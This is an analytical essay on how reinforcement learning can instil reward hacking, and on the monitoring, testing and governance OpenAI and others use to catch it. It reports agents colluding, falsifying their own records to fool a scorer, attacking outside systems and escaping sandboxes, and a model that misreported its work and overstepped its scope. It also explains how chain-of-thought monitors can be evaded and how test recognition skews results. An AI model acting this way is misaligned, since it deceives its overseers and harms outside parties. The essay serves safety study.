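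These experiments used imitation, not RL. The problem was smaller, but still present, when the training examples came from the model itself or included reasoning, both of which are closer to RL. Anthropic observed misconduct that depended on context, which suggests that the effect can occur after RL too. A developer who mixes a few bad environments into a large run could end up with a model that passes the usual tests but misbehaves when its context resembles those environments.

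### Two kinds of alignment training

Besides removing bad environments, developers train models to behave well. Pachocki distinguishes two aims of this training. Goal alignment means the AI tries to accomplish the task it receives. Value alignment means it holds to general principles and acts reasonably when its instructions are unclear or conflict, or when a situation is unlike anything in training. He is mostly concerned with value alignment.

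Pachocki describes two kinds of training in current use. In one, RL also rewards good conduct. A grader, usually another AI, compares the model's actions with a written specification or constitution and adjusts the reward. He says this can work very well in the average case, but it depends on which situations the training covered and how the model generalises from them. The grader also has the same weaknesses as any other checker.

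The other kind draws on pretraining, where the model learned from text describing many honest and decent characters as well as bad ones. Developers can write training documents that encourage good conduct, or try to steer the model toward the better characters it can already imitate. He thinks the weakness is that later RL on very hard objectives can teach the model the motivated reasoning described earlier.

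Jose and Stastny tested a small version of the second approach. They generated about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and repair weaknesses, and trained the model on them before RL. The model seemed to accept this idea, since it defended reward hacking in debates and rated its own hacks less harshly. After learning to hack, however, it was more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents. Its combined scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others (higher is worse).

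A second set of documents linked reward hacking to a tendency to judge actions by their consequences, an association the model did not already have. After RL, the hacking models did judge actions more by their consequences. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can create a new association but do not easily override an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character that pretraining presumably leaves behind. They tested one model, used far less text than a developer might, and tried to change one belief rather than instil good values in general. But they note a related finding by Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) that the effects of alignment documents often did not survive further training.

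Inoculation prompting avoids some of these difficulties because it only has to change how the model interprets the hack in a particular environment, not the model's beliefs about cheating in general. But developers can use it only if they suspect that the environment can be hacked.

### Systematic or incoherent failures

The research so far suggests that RL can teach a model consistent bad habits. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether the failures of capable models will really be so consistent. They split a model's error into two parts:

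error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. Variance measures how much its attempts scatter around that average. The main measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by error. At 0 the model makes the same mistakes every time, and at 1 its mistakes are entirely inconsistent.

Suppose two models attempt a programming task with ten tests, and each passes half of them on average. One passes the same five tests and fails the other five on every attempt, so retrying never helps. Its error is 0.5, all of it from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. The other has an even chance of passing each test on each attempt, so it might do better on a retry. Its error is also 0.5, but half of that comes from variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.5.

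The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models on science questions, software repair and safety questions, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. The difficulty of the questions does not fully explain this. When the researchers divided the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half, variance made up a larger share of the error in the longer half, although both halves were about equally accurate.

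Larger models became more consistent on easy questions but tended to become less consistent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. Averaging over several attempts and giving the model a larger reasoning budget both reduced incoherence. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They think this makes work on reward hacking and badly specified goals relatively more important.

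There are three reasons for caution in applying their result to reward hacking. On the software tasks, error means failing tests, so a model that cheats its way past every test has no error, however systematic the cheating. The measure also covers only results, so an agent that tries a different way into a computer each time, and sometimes succeeds, would have a high variance even if it had the same goal on every attempt. Finally, the models are from 2025, and the tasks were much shorter than the ones agents worked on a year later.

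### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a particular flaw to break into software and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. The agents were both persistent and disorganised. The main source on their behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research, a safety group.

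OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among these 198. The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flags without using the required flaws. They could have submitted these flags and passed, but they had read about the benchmark and wrongly believed that OpenAI's scorer would also check how they had obtained them.

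The agents therefore tried to deceive the scorer. Some built easier versions of the target software, and others looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it studied. It thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, and only secondarily to steal answers. Where METR could see the agents' reasoning about falsified records, it was about fooling the automated scorer, not people.

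The agents' aim stayed much the same for days and across hundreds of agents, which counts against the idea that long tasks mostly produce incoherent failures. But the agents also interfered with one another, damaged their own runs, and put enormous effort into evading a check that did not exist. An observer who measured only their results would have found a lot of variance.

Simple reward-seeking doesn't fully explain the incident either. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. METR found that many knew the attack was out of scope and joined anyway, partly from a general inclination to help their peers. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. The agents' behaviour was more mixed than the broad misconduct in the Anthropic experiment. The incident is good evidence that cheating on a test can escalate into serious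 harm to outsiders, but much weaker evidence that cheating had given the agents harmful aims unrelated to the test.

METR had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, even though copies of that model had joined the attack. METR found that the model made mistakes and often adopted the agents' point of view too readily, so the finer details of the agents' motives are less certain than the number of agents.

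### What RL contributed

OpenAI was evaluating these agents, not training them, so RL can have shaped the July behaviour only through earlier training runs. OpenAI observed some of those runs directly. In May and June, agents in training had already begun to leave messages for each other and had reached the internet without permission. When OpenAI reviewed one run that contributed to the internal model, it found that complicated forms of cheating and serious cases of unauthorised communication became more frequent as training went on. In one training task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software found a way to copy the original instead and received a high reward.

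OpenAI reports that training reinforced the cheating, and says this "may have contributed" to what the model did in July. It also believes the unauthorised communication began as a generalisation from tasks that trained agents to work together. Both explanations are plausible, and the first closely matches the arithmetic of a rare exploit. But both are still inferences, because OpenAI has not reported training a similar model without those rewards or without the cooperative tasks.

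Other causes were also present in July: the agents had impossible tasks and used a very large amount of reasoning, and the evaluation lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. In later tests, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI ran it with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. A habit acquired in training can evidently depend heavily on the setting.

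A model that has hacked once can also become more likely to hack again without any change to its weights. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes a test in which models played ten games of Wordle in a row, remembered the earlier games, and could find the hidden solution if they looked for it. Two of the five models never cheated. The other three often took several games to discover the hack, but after using it once, they almost always used it again. Agents that spent days sharing methods of cheating had far more opportunity to develop this pattern.

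Separating these causes would take experiments. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved, search the training data for similar incidents, and if possible remove parts of that data to see how the behaviour changes. METR could not even query the internal model involved in the July incident, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

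## Can monitoring and testing stand in for a theory?

METR could partly explain why the July agents attacked Hugging Face because the agents had written down their reasoning. OpenAI's main check on its own models, chain-of-thought monitoring, uses the same kind of evidence, and Pachocki calls it the company's "primary bet". A second system, usually another language model, reads the first model's reasoning and flags anything suspicious. The developer can then block the action, have the model try again, or pass the case to a person.

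### The bet on unscored reasoning

Suppose a model cheats on a programming task in two rollouts by making the program exit before the tests run. It states this plan in its chain of thought in only one of them. If the reward depends only on the tests, both rollouts get a reward of 1 and have the same advantage, so the update does not favour the silent one. Training therefore gives the model no direct reason to keep its intentions out of the chain of thought, and it may well write them down because that helps it plan.

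This is why OpenAI does not score the reasoning. Pachocki says the company also hid o1-preview's reasoning from users, mainly to avoid pressure to supervise it and only secondarily to stop others from training their models on it.

Pachocki and Kokotajlo disagree about how to slow AI development, but both signed *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), along with researchers from most of the leading labs. The paper gives two reasons to expect a model's chain of thought to be informative. First, models need written reasoning for hard tasks. A language model computes each token by passing information up through a fixed stack of layers, and a later layer's result can reach an earlier layer only as a written token. Roughly speaking, a model with 100 layers can take at most 100 steps in sequence before it has to write something down, so a plan with 1,000 steps that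 depend on one another must pass through the chain of thought. Second, models often write out reasoning by habit, even when they could have done it silently.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning doesn't catch misconduct that needs no written reasoning. For example, an agent that comes across a password can use it without writing out a plan. Even on a hard task, the model might write out the harmless part of its reasoning and do the rest internally. The words it writes could also lose their ordinary meaning. Pretraining strongly inclines a model to use language as people do, but an outcome reward does nothing to maintain that tendency, and Korbak and colleagues warn that much larger RL runs could make the reasoning drift away from readable English.

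Leaving a model's reasoning unscored removes only the direct pressure on it. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give presentable answers may make its reasoning more presentable too. A length penalty, like the one DeepSeek used for V3.2, rewards a model for leaving out steps. A developer can also create pressure by acting on what the monitor detects. If the developer fixes every environment in which the monitor detects a hack, the remaining hacks are the ones the monitor missed.

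### What happened when OpenAI penalised the reasoning

In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published a study of how reading a model's reasoning helps a monitor, and what developers lose by scoring that reasoning. They trained a reasoning model on programming tasks, and it learned to pass by ending programs early or skipping tests. GPT-4o, a weaker model used as the monitor, caught 60% of these hacks when it saw only the model's actions and 95% when it could read the chain of thought.

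The researchers then made the monitor's judgment part of the reward, so a rollout received a lower reward if its reasoning revealed a hack. A little of this training helped, but with more of it, the model kept cheating and its reasoning no longer revealed the hacks.

The arithmetic of GRPO shows how this can happen. Suppose a model can't solve a task honestly and cheats in all eight attempts, admitting it in six of them. Without the penalty, every attempt earns 1, so the model learns nothing from the group. With a penalty of 1, the six open cheats earn 0 and the two silent ones still earn 1. The silent ones have an advantage of +1.73 and the open ones −0.58, so the update trains the model to conceal its cheating. The penalty also favours honest solutions on tasks that the model can solve, but on tasks that it can't, only concealed cheating earns a reward.

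A developer that finds bad intentions in a model's reasoning therefore can't safely train them away by penalising the model for stating them. It has to fix the training environment or change the model in some other way, without rewarding or penalising what the reasoning says, so that it can still use the reasoning to check whether the change worked.

### How monitorability changed during RL

To find out whether ordinary RL does similar damage, researchers needed a way to measure how much a monitor can learn. The usual score multiplies two rates:

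monitorability = (share of real cases the monitor catches) × (share of innocent cases it clears)

One way to score a monitor is to multiply the share of hacks it catches by the share of honest rollouts it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero because it clears none. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses this score to track two models through RL. It counts a hint or other intervention only if it changes the model's output in at least 5% of cases, because a monitor can't detect an influence that wasn't there.

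OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In some, researchers add a hint to a question and test whether the monitor can tell from the model's reasoning that the hint influenced the answer. Others use problems that can be solved in only a few ways, such as mathematics problems that need a particular theorem, and the monitor has to identify which steps the model took. In the rest, the monitor has to predict something that researchers can check, such as whether the model hacked its reward.

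In almost every setting, monitoring a model's reasoning worked better than monitoring only its actions and answers, and models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor. One exception was a test of whether a model was telling users what they wanted to hear, where the reasoning revealed very little.

OpenAI also applied the tests at successive points in two of its own frontier RL runs. Monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. This was the best published evidence that models remain monitorable during RL at frontier scale, but it came from only two runs, and OpenAI warned that much larger runs might give different results.

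In a separate experiment, OpenAI trained a family of models over a hundredfold range of pretraining compute and gave each the same RL tasks. A small model that reasoned at length could nearly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the small loss of capability a "monitorability tax". Running the small model for longer also takes more compute. OpenAI trained each model only once, and one of them was well off the trend, so the size of the tax is uncertain.

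Early in 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported how often models follow instructions about their own reasoning, such as writing it only in lower-case letters or avoiding certain words. A model that can't do this probably can't disguise its reasoning either. The 13 models tested complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time, and often wrote in their reasoning that they were failing. Larger models had somewhat more control, but RL seemed to reduce it, since a small Olmo model's score fell more than tenfold during training.

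A model's control over its reasoning is only an indirect measure of the danger. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared this control with monitorability across 12 models and found that the relationship depends on which instruction the model must follow and which monitoring test researchers use. For example, a model might be good at writing its reasoning in lower case and still reveal everything a monitor needs.

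### Why the method is weakening

Pachocki gives three reasons why OpenAI can rely on chain-of-thought monitoring less than it once could:

1. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, messages to other AI systems, and the use of tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of these exchanges, so the boundary around the unscored reasoning is harder to maintain.
2. Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
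3. Better pretraining has made models much more capable without any written reasoning.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives figures for the second and third reasons:

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Followed instructions about its reasoning (OpenAI's test, 750 to 1,250 tokens of reasoning) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Followed instructions about its reasoning (UK AI Security Institute's test) | 48% | 93% |
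| Length of mathematics problem it solves half the time without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

GPT-5.5 had scored 1.7% on OpenAI's test, so control rose more than thirtyfold over two model releases. The Institute cautions that Astra may have seen some of the mathematics problems in training, which would inflate its 30.9-minute result. The Institute also found that control still weakens as the reasoning gets longer, and that people can generally follow Astra's compressed style, though more of its phrases have no clear meaning.

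In OpenAI's ordinary tests, which didn't try to make the model hide anything, a monitor that read only the chain of thought did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Most of the difference arose because Astra's chains of thought were shorter, more often empty, and more likely to leave out what the monitor needed. When the researchers compared longer chains of similar length, the gap largely closed in several tests but not all. In one set of health questions, a hint shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning contained what looked like an independent justification. On programming tasks that no honest solution could pass, Astra tended to describe its workarounds as ordinary code organisation, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly called them a way around the rules. OpenAI doesn't think this was necessarily deliberate, but considers it consistent with an increase in motivated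 reasoning.

Monitors given only Astra's actions did better than they had with its predecessor, while monitors given everything generally did worse. In adversarial tests, Astra could evade some of OpenAI's monitors when instructed to, though it showed no ability to hide complex reasoning that it needed to write out.

Astra's control over its reasoning increased during RL training in a way it had not in earlier models, alongside its ability to work without written reasoning. OpenAI hasn't found the cause. It is fairly confident that nobody was scoring the reasoning to any significant extent, and it is also confident that a change in the network's architecture didn't cause the increase.

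Outsiders had suspected the architecture because the press reported that Astra uses recurrent depth. Such a model passes information through the same layers several times before it writes the next token, so a model with 100 layers that loops through them four times could take about 400 steps in sequence without writing anything. Fortune (2026) reports that safety researchers were alarmed, and that Pachocki and several colleagues replied that OpenAI had limited its use of the technique. They have a strong reason to limit it, since the case for monitoring hard tasks depends on models being unable to take many steps in sequence without writing.

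The results for Astra also show that monitorability is hard to predict. Two frontier runs had shown no material loss of monitorability, and RL had made a small open model less able to control its reasoning. Within months, RL made a more capable model better able to control its reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* calls it frightening that OpenAI's main check is the one the company says is weakening.

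### Tests that the model recognises

A developer could respond by relying less on what a model writes and more on what it does. Astra does well by this standard. When OpenAI planted an unauthorised shortcut in some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of attempts at maximum reasoning effort, and Astra never did. OpenAI built this test after the Hugging Face incident and says it did not train Astra on similar traps, so the result is some evidence that good conduct carried over to a new situation.

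But it didn't carry over to every similar situation. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulations of difficult hacking tests that seemed to have been accidentally left connected to the internet. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. A developer that had run only the first test would have seen a rate of zero rather than the 12% in the Institute's test.

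The Institute's result is also hard to interpret, because Astra often considered in its reasoning whether the environment was simulated. Perhaps it attacked only because it thought the targets were fake. In other tests, a model may instead behave well because it suspects that someone is checking.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can grow during RL. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported on an experimental RL run in which the rate at which the model's reasoning showed it believed it was in a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. They had also trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert rule-breaking, and its rate of such behaviour in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, they found that awareness of being tested reduced covert rule-breaking and unawareness increased it. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the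 model getting better at recognising tests.

Apollo later spent three days testing a near-final version of Astra. In one test, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But in 41.1% of samples, Astra's reasoning included a statement that it was being evaluated, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way about Astra's alignment, because Astra so often recognised that it was being evaluated and Apollo had so little time to test it.

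A safety estimate can be much weaker if the model recognises when it is being tested. In the earlier example, 3,000 trials without a failure put the failure rate below about 0.1%. If the model recognises half of the trials as tests and behaves well in them for that reason, only the other 1,500 count and the bound doubles to about 0.2%. If it recognises all of them, the trials put no limit on how often it would fail elsewhere.

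OpenAI has tried to reduce the problem by making tests more like real work. It took 54,218 tasks from its employees' coding sessions and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continue from the same point, while another model simulated the tools. Astra received 34 flags for serious misconduct and GPT-5.6 Sol 73. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. In tasks where neither model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol.

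This is better evidence than an artificial test, but it still depends on the chain of thought. OpenAI judged misconduct in these sessions partly by reading the reasoning, and Astra's reasoning reveals less. OpenAI also counted a model as aware of being tested only if the model said so. A model that recognised a test without saying so would look better behaved and less aware than it was, so losing monitorability also weakens the behavioural tests.

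### Classifiers on the network's activity

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that the company needs ways to audit alignment beyond reading the chain of thought. One that it already uses is to read the network's activations, the numbers that the network computes internally as it processes each token. Researchers record activations while a model behaves honestly and while it behaves deceptively, then fit a formula that separates the two. The simplest version is a weighted sum:

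score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

The a's are activations, the w's are the fitted weights, and b is a constant. When the score passes a threshold, the classifier raises a flag, even if the model has written nothing incriminating.

In early 2025, Apollo researchers tested such classifiers on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 1% of ordinary chat responses, the classifiers caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses in their tests. The researchers considered the method promising but not yet a robust defence.

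Real deception is presumably rare, so even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one response in 10,000 is deceptive, and a classifier catches 95% of deceptive responses but also flags 1% of honest ones. Out of a million responses, it would flag 95 deceptive ones and about 10,000 honest ones, so only about one flag in 100 would be correct. A developer needs a way to sort the flags that takes less work than having people read them all.

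OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes an arrangement of this kind. Classifiers check every token a model generates and pass suspicious cases to a series of automated investigators, each using more compute than the last. These read the model's actions, whatever reasoning is available, and the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. An hour is far better than the several days OpenAI took in July.

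The monitoring covers all RL training and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all use of Astra with tools. OpenAI says it takes roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, so 10,000 GPU-hours of monitored activity would need about 2,000 more. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that OpenAI has not said what share of its total compute is monitored, so outsiders can't calculate how much compute the monitoring uses overall. They also can't judge its benefit, because the announcement gives no detection rate.

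A classifier also has to generalise. Researchers usually get their examples of deception by instructing a model to deceive, and a model that deceives without being told to may have different activations. Training a model against the classifier would be risky, since the model could learn to produce activations that the classifier misses, just as OpenAI's model learned to keep its hacks out of its chain of thought.

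### Training a model to confess

A developer can also ask the model what it did. In its December 2025 study, OpenAI asked models follow-up questions about their answers, such as whether they had used a hint. The replies helped the monitor somewhat, but the reasoning that the models wrote before replying revealed more and helped more.

OpenAI has gone further by training models to confess. After its main answer, the model writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions. A grader rewards the report only for honesty, and the report doesn't affect the reward for the main answer. A model that hacks a programming task therefore keeps its reward of 1 for the task and can earn more by admitting the hack. This removes the usual reason to deny a hack but doesn't discourage the hack itself.

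In December 2025, OpenAI reported results for a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to admit misconduct. In tests designed to provoke misconduct, including reward hacking and covert rule-breaking, the model broke its instructions and then failed to admit it in an average of 4.4% of cases. So confessions have detected several kinds of misconduct, at least when researchers already know what to look for.

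A model's reports of its own misconduct depend on two conditions that a developer can't take for granted. First, the model has to recognise that it did something wrong. If its reasoning concluded that a hack was allowed, it may honestly report that it followed the rules. Second, the grader has to be able to tell during training whether a report is true. The developer must hope that honesty learned on checkable cases carries over to cases nobody can check, which is another prediction about generalisation.

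### Looking for causes inside the network

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model's activations represent and how they produce its behaviour, which could reveal a problem that nobody had thought to train a classifier for. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by training a model with a hidden aim of exploiting known errors in the networks that score its answers. They asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. Three teams had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the aim using interpretability along with other methods. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the aim.

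The experiment shows that researchers can find a hidden aim in a model when they know there is something to find. It doesn't show that they could certify a model as free of hidden aims, because a team that finds nothing may have looked in the wrong place. It also doesn't separate the contribution of interpretability from that of the training data, which gave the successful teams another way to find the aim.

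Interpretability has also helped with evaluation awareness. In 2025, Anthropic researchers testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 found internal representations associated with the suspicion that a situation was fake. When they reran the tests with these representations suppressed, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Developers can use this method to estimate how much a good test result depends on the model recognising the test, without relying on what the model writes. The estimate depends on researchers identifying the right representations, and suppressing them may affect the model in other ways.

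In 2025, Korbak and colleagues thought interpretability would need further breakthroughs before developers could rely on it to oversee agents. They recommended using several kinds of monitoring together, hoping that each would catch what the others missed. Three monitors that each miss 10% of serious misconduct would together miss only 0.1% if their mistakes were independent, but still 10% if they all missed the same cases.

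OpenAI's current checks are not fully independent, because its automated investigators, simulated coding sessions and measure of evaluation awareness all use the chain of thought. A model that writes less there weakens all three. Classifiers, confessions and interpretability would fail in more varied ways. Developers can measure how much the monitors' mistakes overlap by staging misconduct and seeing which monitors catch it. But they can only stage misconduct they have thought of, using models they already have. To know that the same monitors would catch a new kind of misconduct in the next model, they would need some of the theory that monitoring is supposed to replace.

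## What evidence should be required before a run continues

In August 2026, OpenAI had to decide whether its safeguards were good enough to start the largest RL run it had planned. AI companies have since proposed written safety arguments, shared capability limits and new laws to govern such decisions. The August decision is a useful comparison for these proposals because OpenAI described at length what it did while it waited, then gave a one-sentence reason for continuing.

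### OpenAI's August pause and restart

OpenAI had two reasons to stop. The Hugging Face incident had shown that OpenAI's research clusters could not contain its agents. Then, on 7 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. Its *Preparedness Framework*, a voluntary safety policy, requires safeguards during the development of any model at that level, whether or not the company plans to release it.

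Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then reviewed these workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. It also paused RL for two weeks on the latest models meant for deployment, and delayed its largest planned run for longer.

While the large run was on hold, OpenAI carried out smaller training runs and evaluations to see how the models behaved, check the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. Engineers strengthened the isolation of untrusted code and rearranged the network so that compromising one service would not be enough to give a model internet access. The company also changed the training by working on the neural networks that score behaviour, so that they would detect more unsafe actions, and by training the models on more situations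 in which they could harm outside systems.

Smaller runs are a sensible place to look for problems, but they have fewer rollouts in which a rare behaviour can appear, and they usually produce less capable models. A sandbox that contains a model after a short run may therefore not contain it after a long one.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) reports that the company restarted the large run on 28 August "after the new safety and security requirements were put in place". The post includes no results from the smaller runs, no score that a model had to reach, and no estimate of the remaining risk. It does include test results for Astra, which OpenAI was about to release. When people tried to trick Astra into helping with forbidden hacking, it refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra never tried to get around the block when an automatic reviewer stopped one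 of its actions.

OpenAI held back its larger runs for future versions of Astra, and Astra's good conduct is only indirect evidence of how a successor will behave. Refusing malicious users also has little to do with whether a model will break out of its training environment.

Outsiders could check very little of this. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo tested Astra, but OpenAI's post names no outside organisation that examined the large run, its sandboxes or the decision to restart. Outsiders could also check very little of Anthropic's claim, reported in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), that its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. By the end of August, Anthropic had announced a pause of several weeks in its higher-risk RL environments.

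### A second pause and a cancelled release

OpenAI's new requirements soon proved incomplete. In September, a model in training exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and reached the live internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), relaying TechCrunch's reporting, states that the agent got into a public chatbot service and users' images leaked as a result. The leak may have happened before the review began.

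This may not have been the run that OpenAI restarted in August, but the company had designed its new network controls to prevent this kind of access. The containment failed but the monitoring worked, which is a reason to have both and to doubt any argument that relies on only one.

OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. It is unclear how this second pause ended, or whether it has ended completely. In its statement of 30 November, OpenAI refers to the pause in the past tense but gives no restart date and no evidence that justified restarting. TechCrunch asked the company whether the pause was still in effect, and InfoCom reports no answer.

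In the same month, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. She also said it was worse about going ahead with tasks without asking permission, and that it sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

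Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, partly because it stayed within its authorised scope. The next model in the series did so less consistently. This is about the most direct evidence available that a developer shouldn't justify a run with test results from an earlier model.

The cancellation also shows that a check on release comes too late to affect training. OpenAI had already trained the model and begun testing it internally by the time it had its results. Sam Altman described the cancellation as part of the normal course of business, and the company hopes to put the same base model through further RL. If OpenAI had measured deception at regular points during the run, it might have seen the problem develop and stopped earlier. A developer can only do this if it decides beforehand which results would make it stop.

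### OpenAI's guidelines for RL runs

In late September, OpenAI published guidelines on the safeguards and documentation that a frontier RL run should have. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only RL training, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. OpenAI's ideal is a safety case for each run, but it calls this an "aspirational north star" and admits that AI developers will struggle to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

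**Alignment training.** Developers should prevent training from rewarding hacks. OpenAI suggests having both AI agents and people inspect the training tasks, studying what went wrong in earlier runs, and adjusting graders to penalise attempts to exploit the environment. The automated graders should not see the chain of thought, so they will penalise only the hacks that show in a model's actions, and any hack they miss will still be rewarded.

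Developers should also measure alignment during the run, including how often the model recognises a test, and set thresholds beyond which the run cannot continue. Choosing a threshold will be hard. A 10% limit on test recognition would have blocked Astra, whose reasoning mentioned being evaluated in about two-fifths of Apollo's samples, while a 60% limit would allow a model whose good behaviour in tests is very little evidence of alignment.

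**Containment.** OpenAI recommends heavy investment in sandboxes and the systems that host them. Developers should use partly trained versions of the frontier model to attack these defences, and should test every service the model could reach, such as a stored copy of web pages. This test is realistic because the best available attacker is often the model that the sandbox has to contain. But a version from halfway through the run may be a weaker attacker than the finished model. The developer also has to contain that version while it looks for a way out, so OpenAI wants a safety analysis first.

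A live monitoring system should catch as many misaligned actions as possible, even if that means more false alarms. It should alert a person on call and be able to pause the run automatically before any harm results. This is stricter than OpenAI's August rule, which left the pause to staff. An automatic pause still works when the person on call is asleep or reluctant to stop an expensive run. Developers should also store transcripts in a form that nobody can alter later, as OpenAI asked, because some of the July agents had looked for ways to falsify their own records.

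The guidelines also call for a written dissent before a run, in the form of a pre-mortem in which the writer imagines that the run has gone badly and explains why. The run should then go ahead only if the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist all approve it. If something goes wrong later, staff should investigate the cause, and the company should be able to return to an earlier version of the model.

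A written dissent takes little effort and can bring out doubts that staff might otherwise keep to themselves. The three approvals are probably a weaker protection than they look, because all three people work for the company that wants the model. Mowshowitz would add the board and members of the technical staff. He would also count an attempted escape as an incident even if the sandbox stops it or the model gives up for strategic reasons. Successful breaches are presumably much rarer than attempts, so if OpenAI calculated a failure rate from breaches alone, it would take longer to notice that attempts were becoming more common.

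Sean Heelan, a security researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that OpenAI assumes its RL must take place and promises to keep incidents to a minimum. He thinks a company should instead train only if it can first guarantee that it won't interfere with other people's systems. No developer can promise a failure rate of exactly zero, so in practice his standard would also need a maximum acceptable failure rate, but it would put the burden of proof on the developer.

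### OpenAI's practice in November

By 18 November, OpenAI had adopted at least some of this. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages for a model: research (which includes training), use by OpenAI's employees, and release. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. OpenAI relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment. Alignment and controls on the surrounding software become more important as the model gains wider access.

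OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models only without live internet access. It runs the model in a sandbox inside a virtual machine, which isolates it from the underlying computer, and cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet, escape, or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. In July and again in September, agents had managed at least one of these things without anyone asking them to.

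The reviews in this account take place between stages, but a long RL run falls entirely within the research stage. Whether the run continues would therefore depend mostly on the monitoring, approvals and stopping rules in the September guidelines. OpenAI writes that its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, "may" review the company's decisions, which leaves open how often it does. Under the Preparedness Framework, the group makes recommendations that the company's leaders can reject.

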